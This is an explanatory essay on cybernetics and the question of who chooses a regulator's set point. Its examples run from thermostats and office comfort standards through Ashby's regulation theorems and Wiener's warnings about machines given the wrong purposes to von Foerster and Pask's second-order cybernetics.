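# Second-order cybernetics and who sets a regulator's goals

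## How a regulator works and where its goal comes in

Cybernetics is the study of regulation, the way a machine, an organism or an organisation keeps something steady or on course by acting on information about the results of its earlier actions. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener popularised the name in a 1948 book. He took it from the Greek word for a steersman, who corrects the rudder according to how the ship responds. From the late 1960s a group of cyberneticians began to examine the people who study and design such systems, and their branch became known as second-order cybernetics.

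A regulator is anything that acts to keep a variable near a target despite disturbances. It can be as small as a thermostat or as large as a government planning office. A regulator can work without having chosen its target, just as a steersman can hold a course without having chosen the port. How a regulator works does not determine who should choose its target.

### The parts of the loop

Engineers describe very different regulators with the same few parts. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, introduces them with a household furnace. The regulated variable is the quantity that someone wants to hold steady, here the temperature of a room. A sensor measures it. The set point is the target value, or range of acceptable values, and in a house somebody dials it in. The controller inside the thermostat then works out the error:

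error = set point − measured value

The effector, which engineers usually call the actuator, is the device that can change the variable. In this case it is the furnace. A disturbance is any influence that pushes the variable away from its set point, such as heat leaking through the walls, wind or an open door.

When the room is colder than the set point, the error is positive and the thermostat opens the gas valve. The furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it, so the temperature rises. When it is slightly above the set point, the thermostat shuts the furnace off. The room then cools to slightly below the set point, and the cycle starts again. Each action changes the sensor's next reading, which determines the next action. This loop is called feedback, or closed-loop control. A heater on a simple timer has no such loop, so it burns as much gas on a mild day as on a freezing one.

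In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) give two older examples. On a steam engine, a pair of spinning weights move apart as the engine speeds up, and a linkage closes the throttle. In the human body, insulin and glucagon keep blood glucose at about 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres. People chose the engine's running speed but not the body's glucose level. The term goal-setter covers both cases because it means the person, group or process that fixes a regulator's set point.

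Feedback is powerful, and a little arithmetic shows what the power consists of. In Pearson's simplified model of a car's cruise control, each degree of throttle adds 10 miles per hour and each 1% of uphill slope takes off 5. Without feedback, a car set for 65 mph drops to 60 on a 1% slope. With feedback, and a controller that multiplies the error by 10, the speed settles at:

speed = (100/101) × set point − (5/101) × slope in per cent

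The same hill now slows the car by only about a twentieth of a mile per hour. The loop has cut the effect of the disturbance by a factor of 101, but the car still travels at almost the speed the driver sets. A driver who chooses 65 gets about 64.4, and in the same model a driver who chooses 95 gets about 94.1. So the better the regulator, the less the hills affect the car's speed and the more that speed depends on the number someone chose. Engineers can remove the remaining shortfall by raising the reference value by 1%. The car then travels at the chosen speed, but the equations contain no term for whether that speed is sensible.

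### One room, two targets

Suppose it is 5 °C outdoors and each kilowatt of steady heating warms a room by 3 °C. Holding the room at 20 °C, a rise of 15 °C above the outdoor temperature, takes 5 kW. Holding it at 23 °C, a rise of 18 °C, takes 6 kW.

Heat loss equals the temperature difference multiplied by the leakiness of the building, as in *Smarter heating*, Life Itself's web copy of a chapter by the physicist David MacKay. The numbers are also realistic. A rise of 3 °C per kilowatt corresponds to a leakiness of 8 kilowatt-hours a day per degree, close to the 7.7 that MacKay calculated for his own semi-detached house, built around 1940.

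If the controller is good enough to leave no residual error, the sensor reads 20 °C in one case and 23 °C in the other once the heating has settled, and the error is zero in both. If the outdoor temperature then falls to 2 °C, the heating rises to 6 kW or 7 kW and the error returns to zero. The warmer setting uses 20% more heat on the original day, and the people in the room may like it more or less. The error reflects neither the extra heat nor their comfort. It measures only the difference between the room temperature and the set point, so a zero error is evidence that the regulator works but cannot show that the set point is right.

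A more sophisticated controller could weigh the price of gas against the occupants' comfort and select the temperature itself, but somebody would still have to decide how much extra comfort is worth in gas. That weighting would set the goal, as the dial did before. Pearson describes learning thermostats that detect whether anyone is at home and infer a preferred temperature from the patterns they observe. Their designers have also made a choice, which is to treat past behaviour as good evidence of what the occupants want. It may be poor evidence in a house where one person controls the dial.

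### What somebody decides before the loop runs

At least five choices come before regulation: which variable to regulate, whose measurement to rely on, what target to set, how much deviation to tolerate, and who bears the burden.

The choice of variable is easy to overlook because it often follows from what is easy to measure. Comfort depends on air temperature, humidity, air movement, radiant heat, clothing and activity. But according to ASHRAE, a society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, building codes generally consider only air temperature.

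Measurement matters because conditions at the sensor can differ from conditions where people are. In an example from Pearson, a thermostat is set to 68 °F (20 °C) but hangs near a roaring fire in the living room, and a person working in the study is still cold. One of the textbook's authors had this happen at home after he put new ovens on the other side of the wall from the thermostat. Now, when dinner is baking on a cold day, the thermostat registers a warm enough temperature while he freezes in his study.

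Targets vary between times and places. Life Itself reports that the average winter temperature in British houses was 13 °C in 1970, while many people now seem to think 17 °C unbearably cold. Japanese government guidelines recommended setting air conditioning to 28 °C, while MacKay was complaining of buildings cooled to 18 °C in summer. He also doubted that a home needs a single fixed target. He advised leaving the thermostat at 13 or 15 °C and turning it up for a while whenever one feels cold, much as library readers can switch on lights when they need them.

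A furnace must be able to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day of the year. Keeping the temperature within a narrow range also requires distributing that heat quickly, which takes better equipment. Allowing a wider range saves money, but the occupants have to put up with colder and hotter hours.

### The office comfort standard

Engineers have written down many of these choices for offices. ASHRAE's Standard 55 specifies indoor conditions that a "substantial majority (80%)" of occupants should find acceptable. One of its central methods comes from the international standard ISO 7730, now in its fourth edition (ISO, 2025). The method predicts the average rating that a group of people would give their surroundings on a scale from cold to hot, and from this the percentage who will be dissatisfied. Its inputs include air temperature, humidity, air speed, clothing and the occupants'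 metabolic rate, meaning the heat their bodies give off. The goal is therefore defined by occupants' predicted opinion, though the thermostat still regulates air temperature.

The tolerance is also explicit, allowing up to one person in five to be dissatisfied. How many people count as dissatisfied depends partly on the counting method. The researcher Federico Tartarini warns that treating people who feel "slightly cool" or "slightly warm" as neutral underestimates discomfort.

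In August 2015, Maastricht researchers Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt argued in *Nature Climate Change* that the model's metabolic rate was too high for women. The model assumed 58 watts per square metre of body surface, a figure based on an average man aged 40 and weighing 70 kilograms, as Science News' *Building standards aren’t to blame for chilly offices* explains. Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt measured 16 young women doing light office work as the room temperature varied. The women averaged 48 watts per square metre, so the assumed figure was about 21% too high for them. A person who gives off less heat needs warmer surroundings to stay in balance, and the women were comfortable between 23 and 26 °C, a higher range than previous calculations had indicated.

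The researchers' own summary gave a larger figure, an overestimate of up to 35%. Maastricht University's *Energy-efficient buildings by taking into account female metabolism* put women's metabolic rate 20 to 35% below men's. This is a stronger claim, because if a woman's rate were 35% below the assumed one, the assumption would be too high by more than half.

ASHRAE replied on 4 August, the day after publication, and FacilitiesNet's *ASHRAE* (2015) includes the full text. Bjarne Olesen, an ASHRAE board member and former chair of the Standard 55 committee, said the researchers had misread the basis of the standard. The original comfort research used more than 1,000 subjects, half of them women. Men and women preferred the same temperatures when they did the same sedentary work in the same type of clothing, so in his view a lower metabolic rate for women would not change the recommendations.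 He also criticized the new study for measuring 16 women and no men. When women in real offices do prefer warmer rooms, he said, the reason is clothing, because women dress for summer while men keep wearing suits.

According to a longer version of the reply from REHVA, the European federation of heating and ventilation associations, men preferred 25.4 °C and women 25.8 °C in one comparison. In another, with 32 people of each sex, men preferred 25.0 °C and women 25.1 °C. Women's skin is slightly cooler and they lose slightly less heat by evaporation, which offsets their lower metabolism.

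On the narrow point, the standards body has the stronger argument. Measurements of sixteen women can show that 58 watts was the wrong figure for them, but not that a temperature derived mainly from people's own ratings is wrong. Gail Brager, a building scientist at Berkeley, made a similar point to Science News. She thought the study was well done but did not expect more varied metabolic rates to change the model.

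The reply is less reassuring about the other choices. REHVA cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which women were more likely than men to express dissatisfaction with the temperature, by a ratio of 1.74, and reports that women are more sensitive to departures from the optimum, especially on the cool side. If so, the same temperature band can serve women less well than men even when both have the same ideal temperature, because a room one degree too cool troubles more women than men. Olesen's point about clothing raises a similar problem. If the thermostat suits men in jackets, women will be cold; if managers follow the standard, he said, "the women would be satisfied, but maybe not the men". Better measurement would help predict who will be uncomfortable at each setting, but people would still have to decide whose discomfort should count for more and who ought to change clothes.

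Many managers do not follow the recommended temperatures. According to Science News, no standard controls who sets the thermostat. A 2009 study of 100 office buildings found that they averaged 22.9 °C in summer, cooler than the 23.4 °C average in winter. Olesen's explanations included cheap energy, the need to remove humidity, and a belief that air conditioning is not working unless the room feels a little cold.

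In *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021) analysed 38,851 survey responses from 435 office buildings in the United States. Some 38% of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, nearly double the 20% limit, and almost two-thirds of the dissatisfied were women. Among the women, 42% said the temperature interfered with their work. These figures may overstate the problem across the country, since people chose whether to answer and 45% of the surveys came from California. The most common source of dissatisfaction among both men and women was a perceived lack of control over the temperature, which is a complaint about who sets the goal at least as much as about the goal itself.

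People can still disagree about the temperature when the thermostat is within reach. *Thermostat wars*, a study of households, found that men were more likely to report that negotiations over the heating ended in agreement or compromise, while women were marginally more likely to report conflict.

### Two kinds of cybernetics, four views of the goal

In cybernetics, the observer is whoever draws a system's boundary, describes the system and ascribes a purpose to it. First-order cybernetics studies regulated systems from outside. The observer specifies the system's purpose but is not part of the description. For example, an engineer might say that a furnace is there to hold a room at 20 °C. Second-order cybernetics studies systems that include the observer. A manager who decides what an office's air conditioning is for, and who also works in that office, belongs in the description and must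 account for their own purposes.

Heinz von Foerster, who taught at the University of Illinois, drew this distinction in 1974, according to *Second-order cybernetics* (Scott, 2021). In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (1979), he contrasted the cybernetics of observed systems with the cybernetics of observing systems.

There are four views of where a regulator's goal comes from. In the engineer's view, a customer, an owner or a designer supplies it from outside the regulator. Von Foerster and the British cybernetician Gordon Pask held that people inside a system should set their own purposes. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana held that purposes exist only in observers' descriptions and in what people want, not in the systems themselves. Political critics of government by feedback argued that the choice of goals is political, and that officials and experts hide that choice when they take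 the goals as given.

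## The engineer's view: the goal comes from outside the regulator

Most engineers treat the set point as part of the customer's specification. The customer decides what to hold steady and within what limits, and the engineer builds a regulator to do it. Choosing the goal and designing the regulator are then separate jobs, usually done by different people, and there are good reasons to keep them separate.

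### Why keep the two jobs apart

Suppose a town council wants to keep a lake's level between 2.0 and 2.4 metres, and hires a contractor to build automatic gates at the outlet. The contract specifies the range, the largest inflow the gates must handle, and the share of days on which the level must stay within the range, say 98%.

If someone's jetty is under water at 2.3 metres, the level is still within the range the council set, so the owner should complain to the council. The contractor has to explain a level of 2.8 metres after moderate rain. It would be hard to hold anyone to account if the contractor also chose the range, because the contractor could always say that 2.8 metres was better for the fish.

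For the same reason, a target fixed beforehand makes performance testable. An inspector with no opinion on how high the lake should be can read the gauge for a year and report whether the gates kept the water at the target level.

If the council also wants the lake 20 centimetres lower after an election, it can enter two new numbers without hiring new engineers or asking the old ones to agree. A regulator that holds any target about equally well, like the cruise control, is valuable to a client because the client keeps control of the result.

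Another argument for separating the choice of goal from the design of the regulator is that engineers have no standing to make that choice. Knowing how to build a sluice gate doesn't qualify someone to decide whether farmers or boat owners should get the water level they prefer. A hired engineer who settled that question would be exercising a power that nobody had granted. The separation protects the public from this, and it also protects engineers from blame for decisions they did not make.

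The engineer's view assumes that the client is entitled to choose the goal, but it includes no test for that entitlement. An elected council has a fair claim to choose, stronger than that of an office landlord who sets the temperature for other people's staff.

### Purpose as steering

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), one of the founding papers of cybernetics, seems at first to contradict this view, because it holds that some machines have purposes of their own. In it, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to make purpose a respectable scientific concept. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

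Their method was to ignore what is inside an object and study only its output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning the outside events that modify it. They then classified behaviour by a series of divisions:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event.
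- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that signals from the goal correct the object's course on the way. A snake striking at a frog probably gets no such signals, because the strike is over before its nerves could carry them.
- Teleological behaviour is predictive if the object aims at where the goal is going to be. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards the mouse's future position.

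Scientists distrusted teleology, the explanation of events by their purposes, because it seemed to let a later event cause an earlier one. Feedback removes that difficulty because the object's present error steers it, as in a thermostat. The error is measured here against the final state that an observer interprets as the object's purpose.

The paper distinguishes machines that people design or use for a purpose from machines whose own behaviour is purposeful. A clockmaker designs a clock for a purpose, but the clock's behaviour is orderly without being purposeful, because its movement is not directed at any final condition. People use guns for definite purposes, but a gun can also be fired at random. The paper calls machines such as a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", because the torpedo corrects its own course using signals from the target.

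Two purposes are therefore involved, that of the people who make or use the machine and the machine's own. The clock serves only the first, while the torpedo is supposed to have the second as well. "Intrinsic" here means that the steering happens inside the torpedo. The paper does not address how a particular ship came to be the target.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors also offered medical evidence that the same analysis fits machines and people. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal in the other direction, overshoot further, and swing ever more widely until it misses. Similarly, patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, look normal at rest, but when they try to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function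 is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

This is good evidence that a hand lifting a glass depends on error correction, but not that wanting a drink consists of error correction. In describing voluntary action, Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that a person who drinks selects a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions, and the movement then follows automatically. Their theory of feedback covers the movement but not the choice of purpose, which the crew makes in the torpedo's case.

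### Jonas's objection

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas attacked the theory at this point in "A Critique of Cybernetics", published in the journal *Social Research* in 1953. He distinguished having a purpose from carrying one out. A target-seeking machine has a sensor, a motor and a connection between them, and the 1943 definition requires nothing more. An animal also senses and moves, but it connects the two by wanting something. It has to keep taking in food to go on existing, so success and failure matter to it. A torpedo exists whether or not it is running. It has no goal of its own, so when it misses the ship, it fails to achieve ours.

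A defender of the 1943 paper can answer that its definition of purpose concerned only behaviour. The captain of the target ship will better predict what the torpedo does next if he treats it as trying to hit him than if he treats it as a drifting log. The word "purpose" is therefore useful for prediction, and Jonas's argument does not change that.

But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" claims more than that the concept of purpose is useful. It calls the torpedo's purpose intrinsic and bases the concept on voluntary action, whose purpose it describes as "a physiological fact" and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation, although it has just defined purposeful behaviour by how it may be interpreted. The purpose of a person drinking is then a fact about the person, while the torpedo's purpose depends on someone's interpretation. Jonas's distinction explains that difference and the 1943 theory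 does not. The theory fails as an account of what it is to have a purpose, but it remains a good account of how some things reach a goal once they have been given one.

The engineer can accept all of this. If a torpedo has no goal of its own, the goal it serves belongs to the people who aimed it, and they are to blame if it sinks the wrong ship. Although Jonas was a critic of cybernetics, his argument supports the engineer's view better than the 1943 paper did, because it explains why nobody can pass responsibility to a regulator. A regulator has nothing at stake, so it is not someone who could take responsibility.

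### Ashby's table of outcomes

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who became one of the main theorists of cybernetics, found a way to study regulation without settling what purpose is. His 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes regulation as something like a game. A disturbance occurs, the regulator responds, and a table gives the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response. The set of acceptable outcomes is given in advance, and the regulator succeeds if its response produces one of them whatever the disturbance.

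Here is a small table of this kind, with three disturbances, three responses and three outcomes:

| | Response r1 | Response r2 | Response r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disturbance d1** | a | b | c |
| **Disturbance d2** | b | c | a |
| **Disturbance d3** | c | a | b |

If the only acceptable outcome is a, the regulator can get it every time by answering d1 with r1, d2 with r3 and d3 with r2. If it is b, the answers r2, r1 and r3, in the same order, work every time, and if it is c, so do r3, r2 and r1.

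Each of the three disturbances allows three responses, so there are 27 possible rules for answering them. Exactly three of those rules hold the outcome constant, one for each letter. A regulator that knows the whole table could follow any of the three without error. But if a suits the farmers and b suits the boat owners, the table gives an engineer no reason to aim for one over the other.

Real tables are seldom so even. Suppose r2 develops a fault and produces a new outcome, e, instead of a under d3. The regulator can then no longer achieve a when d3 occurs, but it can still achieve b or c every time. The engineer should tell the client, who may well then choose differently. Knowing the available means can therefore rule out goals or show that they are hard to achieve, but it doesn't rank the goals that remain. A client might reasonably prefer getting a most of the time to getting b every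 time.

Ashby applied the same thought to organisation in general. In his 1962 paper *Principles of the self-organizing system*, he argued that whether an organisation is good depends on the criterion and the setting, so no organisation is good in an absolute sense.

### Two theorems about good regulators

Ashby's best-known result, the law of requisite variety, sets a limit on what any regulator can achieve. Variety here means the number of distinguishable possibilities. The law applies to tables in which, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, as they do in each column of the original table above. In that case:

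number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

A regulator with fewer responses than there are disturbances has to use the same response for several of them, and by assumption those disturbances then lead to different outcomes. With only r1 available, all three outcomes occur. With r1 and r2, at least two must occur, since 3 ÷ 2 is more than 1. The regulator needs all three responses to hold the outcome to one. Measuring variety by logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

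In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby connected the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The theorem concerns how much error a correction channel, a second line carrying corrections, can remove from a noisy message. A regulator's responses counter disturbances as these corrections counter noise. Both results take for granted a standard of what counts as correct. In a telegram, the sender sets that standard, because a letter is an error only if it differs from the one the sender meant.

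The law does not determine which outcomes are acceptable, or how many. With only r1 and r2, the regulator cannot guarantee a, but it can guarantee "a or b" by answering d1 and d2 with r1 and d3 with r2. So a client who finds that a regulator has too few responses can pay for more of them or accept a wider range of outcomes. Whether the wider range is good enough depends on who has to live with outcome b.

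The good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), states that, under very broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the regulator's states correspond to the system's. Engineers had previously regarded modelling the system as one optional way to design a complex regulator.

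In this argument, a regulator is more successful the less its outcomes vary. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in one way and sometimes in another. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could reduce the variation by always using the response that leads to the more common outcome, so it was not as successful as possible. If they lead to the same outcome, one of the responses is unnecessary, so the regulator was not as simple as possible. The best and simplest regulator therefore has one response to each state of the system. It is a "model" of the system only in the thin sense that its responses correspond to the system's states in a fixed way, and it doesn't need anything like a picture or a theory of the system.

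In the table above, the rules (r1, r3, r2) and (r2, r1, r3) are both models of the disturbances in this sense. The first always produces a and the second always produces b. Both are perfect by the theorem's measure because the outcome never varies. A regulator that always produced c would score equally well, even if c were a disaster. So an accurate model doesn't show that the regulator's goal is good. An excellent model of the economy would help a planning ministry reach whatever target it had, even a bad one.

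### Can a regulator set its own goal?

One reply to the engineer is that a clever enough machine might find its own goals. Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that seems to support this. It had a few essential variables that had to stay within limits for it to keep working. According to the introduction to a later reprint of *Principles of the self-organizing system*, when a change in the surroundings pushed these variables outside their limits, a higher level of the machine reset the lower level's connections at random. If the new connections worked, the homeostat "survived", and if not, it "expired".

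The homeostat found its own means, since no designer chose the connections on which it finally settled, but Ashby set the limits that triggered its search. Describing the homeostat as surviving also raises Jonas's question again, because when it fails, someone has to reset it, but nothing has gone badly for the machine itself.

Ashby denied that a machine could reorganise itself. A machine's organisation, in his terms, is the rule that turns each of its states into the next. If that rule appears to change, the cause is either outside the machine or part of a larger machine whose own rule has stayed the same. The same argument applies to goals. A learning thermostat adjusts its set point by a rule its designers chose, and a more elaborate device might revise that rule by following another. However many levels of rules the builders add, they or their clients supply the top one.

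In animals, the chain ends with evolution rather than a client, because evolution produced their bodies' set points. The engineer's view therefore applies to artefacts. It becomes doubtful when the regulated system is made up of people, who can discuss and change their own rules.

Ashby returned to the subject in "Setting Goals in Cybernetic Systems" (1972). Conant (1981) placed this paper first in the part on information flows when he collected Ashby's papers in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*. The heading fits because a goal is also information that has to get into the regulator from somewhere. Picking out one acceptable outcome from three takes about 1.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 3. Few real goals are that simple. With 10 possible outcomes, a client could call any of 1,023 non-empty sets acceptable, and with 20 there are more than a million. Clients get round this by giving a short rule,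 such as "below 2.4 metres", which is easy to pass on but covers many cases they never thought about.

### Wiener's warnings

Norbert Wiener worried about such cases for most of his later career. In December 1948 Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's book on cybernetics in *Le Monde*. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, that would collect information about a population, predict how people would probably behave, and work out the best decisions for the state. He saw some attraction in it, given how badly politicians governed. He also feared that the state would become the best-informed player in every game and might deliberately commit injustice to secure the statistical happiness of the masses.

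Wiener discussed the review in a 1950 book about the social effects of cybernetics. He thought the machine was far too crude to seize power, but he feared that a person or a group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He also feared that political leaders, even without machines, would manage their populations by techniques as narrow as a machine's. If, as the engineer's view holds, the goal always comes from outside the regulator, a better regulator gives more power to the people who supply the goal.

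In the same book Wiener complained that Americans admired "know-how" and neglected what he called "know-what", the ability to decide what our purposes should be. He added that people who hand their responsibility to a machine will find it coming back to them. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), he returned to this problem and described people he called gadget worshippers, who like machines partly because a machine seems objective and can take the blame for a dangerous decision. Clear responsibility was the first advantage of separating ends from means, but Wiener saw that the separation can also make responsibility unclear, because the client can blame the machine and the engineer can blame the client.

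Wiener's most quoted warning comes from his 1960 *Science* article, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". If people use a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". One example was a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring the games do not match the country's real goals, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive.

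Such a machine would pass every test its clients had written, because testing shows whether a regulator meets its specification, and in Wiener's example the specification is wrong. Speed makes the error harder to correct. A council that dislikes the level of its lake can look at the water and enter new numbers next month. A government may also be free to change a weapon's goal, but it cannot do so in time if the weapon acts before anyone has understood what it is doing.

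Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, published a refutation in *Science* the same year. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. This is the purest form of the engineer's view, and Samuel was probably right about where the machine's purposes come from. But his argument does not answer Wiener, who had not claimed that the machine would want anything, because an intention that nobody would have approved can still follow exactly from the programmer's rules.

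Wiener advised the people who give machines their purposes to think harder before they start. That is sound advice for a council ordering sluice gates. Dubarle's machine raises a different difficulty because it would regulate citizens, who have purposes in Jonas's full sense. Their purposes may differ from the ones the state has put into the machine, and the officials who choose its goals are citizens too. Pask later distinguished between stipulating a purpose for a system and stipulating one's own purpose within it, a distinction that bears on the officials' position.

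## Von Foerster and Pask: people inside a system should set their own purposes

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna, argued that if people do not set their own purposes in a social system, somebody else will. He used Pask's distinction between the purpose a person gives a system and the person's own purpose. For example, an official who sets the target level of a lake may also have her own purpose because she keeps a boat on it.

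### How the idea arose

Von Foerster traced second-order cybernetics to an address, published in 1968, that the American anthropologist Margaret Mead gave at the founding meeting of the American Society for Cybernetics. According to the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville's *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004), Mead described cybernetics as a language that many disciplines could share and urged the new society to organise itself on cybernetic principles. Specialists in regulation would then have to look at how they regulated themselves.

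Von Foerster (1991), in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, recalled sending Mead a transcript of her address and asking for corrections and a title. She did not reply, and when he telephoned her museum he learned that she was away in the Pacific, so he edited the speech himself and made up the title it became known by, "Cybernetics of Cybernetics".

Von Foerster may also have changed Mead's idea. In *Cybernetics's Reflexive Turns*, Klaus Krippendorff (2008) reports that von Foerster claimed to have clarified her "somewhat confused ideas". Krippendorff, who had heard Mead's address, reread it and thought she might have meant something quite different. She worried about what cybernetic systems would do to society and feared, for example, that the Soviet Union would link thousands of giant computers to control everything within its borders. She wanted cyberneticians to take responsibility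 for such effects. Mead was asking specialists to answer to the public, whereas von Foerster went on to ask each observer to account for their own observing.

Pask extended the meaning of "goal", as his subtitle put it, in a 1969 paper on cybernetics in the behavioural sciences. In 1974 von Foerster published a collection of cybernetic texts, again called *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*. It grew out of a course he had organised at Illinois with money from the *Whole Earth Catalog*, an American counterculture publication. Krippendorff notes that von Foerster merely defined first-order and second-order cybernetics in the collection, in a phrase each. He made the argument itself in a short 1979 talk with the same title.

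### The argument of 1979

Von Foerster started from Maturana's proposition that "Anything said is said by an observer" and added the corollary that anything said is said *to* an observer. He admitted that both were close to tautologies, but together they connect observers, language and society. A description needs someone to make it, someone to receive it, and a language that joins the two. Von Foerster considered two observers joined by a language to be the nucleus of a society. Neither observers, language nor society comes first.

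So describing a system is a social act. A manager who writes that the air conditioning is there to keep staff productive is writing for somebody, perhaps the board, and the staff might describe its purpose differently to one another.

Von Foerster then attacked the rule of objectivity, which says that "the properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations." He called the rule nonsense because an observer without properties could not describe anything. He did not recommend subjectivity either, since the negation of a nonsensical statement is also nonsense. Instead, he asked what the properties of an observer are, which people can only answer by observing their own observing. Logicians had banned this kind of self-reference because it produces paradoxes such as "I am a liar", but von Foerster believed that recent mathematical work, including a calculus by the Chilean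 biologist Francisco Varela, had made it manageable.

Von Foerster's example was obscenity. US Supreme Court justices occasionally try to list the properties that make an object obscene. If Mr X calls a painting obscene, von Foerster said, we learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting.

Von Foerster then brought in Pask's distinction between two ways an observer can enter a system. In what von Foerster called a first-order stipulation, the observer stipulates the system's purpose, as the official does when she writes that the gates are there to keep the lake between 2.0 and 2.4 metres. In a second-order stipulation, the observer stipulates her own purpose, as the official does when she admits that she would like 2.4 metres because she sails.

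He concluded from this that social cybernetics must be second-order cybernetics, so that observers who enter the system can set their own purposes and are therefore autonomous. Otherwise, he warned, somebody else will set a purpose for us, and people will be able to excuse what they do by saying, "I am not responsible for my actions; I just obey orders."

### The missing premise

The argument moves from how people describe systems to how they ought to live in them. But even if its premises about observers are true, they don't show that a slave owner is wrong. He could agree that every description depends on an observer, then say that he is the observer on his plantation, that he has decided what the place and everyone on it are for, and that he takes full responsibility. He does not claim to have discovered an objective purpose and he obeys nobody's orders, yet the people he has enslaved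 still have no say.

The warning that somebody else will determine our purposes is often correct as a prediction, but it does not show that we should set our own. People accept purposes from others whenever they join an orchestra or follow a doctor's treatment, and many are glad to. The conclusion needs a moral premise, such as that people who can choose purposes and answer for them are entitled to do so, and that nobody may impose a purpose on them without a justification they could accept. Under that premise, the slave owner is plainly in the wrong and the conductor is not. The premise is attractive, but it comes from ethics, and an engineer who had never heard of second-order cybernetics could hold it just as firmly.

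Mick Ashby, who looks after the digital archive of Ross Ashby's work, calls it a non sequitur to claim that second-order cybernetics addresses ethics. In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm*, he argues that seeing the need for ethical systems does not enable anyone to build them, just as seeing the need for a vaccine does not produce one. A cybernetician who reflects on her own role can still build something harmful, so in his view second-order cybernetics can serve good or evil.

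Mick Ashby is right about that, but his complaint about the word "observer" is weaker. He argues that an observer as such has no purpose except observing, so a name like "modeler" or "auditor" would tell us more. But Pask's distinction was about purposes from the start, and Ashby's own table of definitions, adapted from one by Stuart Umpleby, gives Pask's version of second-order cybernetics as "the purpose of the modeler".

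Under the premises about observers, an official who announces that the purpose of the economy is growth can't use the excuse that he found this out by measuring it. He has to admit that he or somebody else chose it.

Von Foerster could have reached this point without rejecting objectivity. Two inspectors can read the gauge on the lake and both write down 2.3 metres. They need eyesight to do it, but the number doesn't depend on which of them reads it, and that is what most people mean by an objective measurement. Asked what the lake is for, one inspector may say irrigation and the other sailing, and no gauge can settle the disagreement. Purposes, unlike water levels, depend on who is speaking. This shows that somebody must be responsible for a regulator's goal, but not who should have chosen it.

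### Decidable and undecidable questions

Von Foerster returned to responsibility in a talk to family therapists in Paris, recorded in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*. He divided questions into two kinds. Whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 3 is decidable, because the rules of arithmetic fix the answer. (It is divisible, since its digits add up to 33.) A decidable question can still be very hard. Mathematicians did not prove Fermat's last theorem, for example, until a few years after the talk. An undecidable question is one that no rules force us to answer in a particular way, and his example was how the universe began.

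Von Foerster then postulated, "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." Here "decide" means "choose." We can choose an answer only when the rules don't already settle it, and because we choose freely, we are responsible for the answer we give.

The origin of the universe is a confusing example of an undecidable question, because astronomers have evidence about it. When two colleagues raised this point, von Foerster compared the situation to choosing a game, in a reply that Ben Sweeting quotes in *Undeciding the Decidable*. People who agree to play astrophysics, with its telescopes and spectroscopy, will reach certain conclusions by its rules, but those rules cannot settle whether to play it in the first place. Undecidability in his sense is therefore different from a lack of evidence. It is also looser than the logician Kurt Gödel's sense. Gödel proved in 1931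 that certain formal systems contain statements they can neither prove nor refute. Von Foerster's ethics shares the term with this theorem but gets no support from it.

The distinction works well for set points. Once people have agreed on a survey method, they can find out whether 80% of an office's occupants accept the temperature. They cannot learn from the survey whether 80% is enough. An engineer would say much the same, but von Foerster also concluded that whoever picks the 80% may not claim to have had no choice. He listed some ways people make that claim. In a hierarchy, everyone can say they were told to do it. Politicians say they have no choice but to do X, when they could have said they had several choices and picked X. And he thought objectivity reduces the observer to a copying machine, which nobody can hold responsible.

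However, he also inferred from the lack of a rule compelling an answer that nobody can know who is right, which doesn't follow. Reasons can favour one answer without compelling it. A council that floods a dozen houses to give three yachts deeper moorings has chosen badly, even though no calculation forced it to choose otherwise. If all answers were equally good, responsibility would mean only admitting that the choice was one's own, and nobody could be blamed for what they chose.

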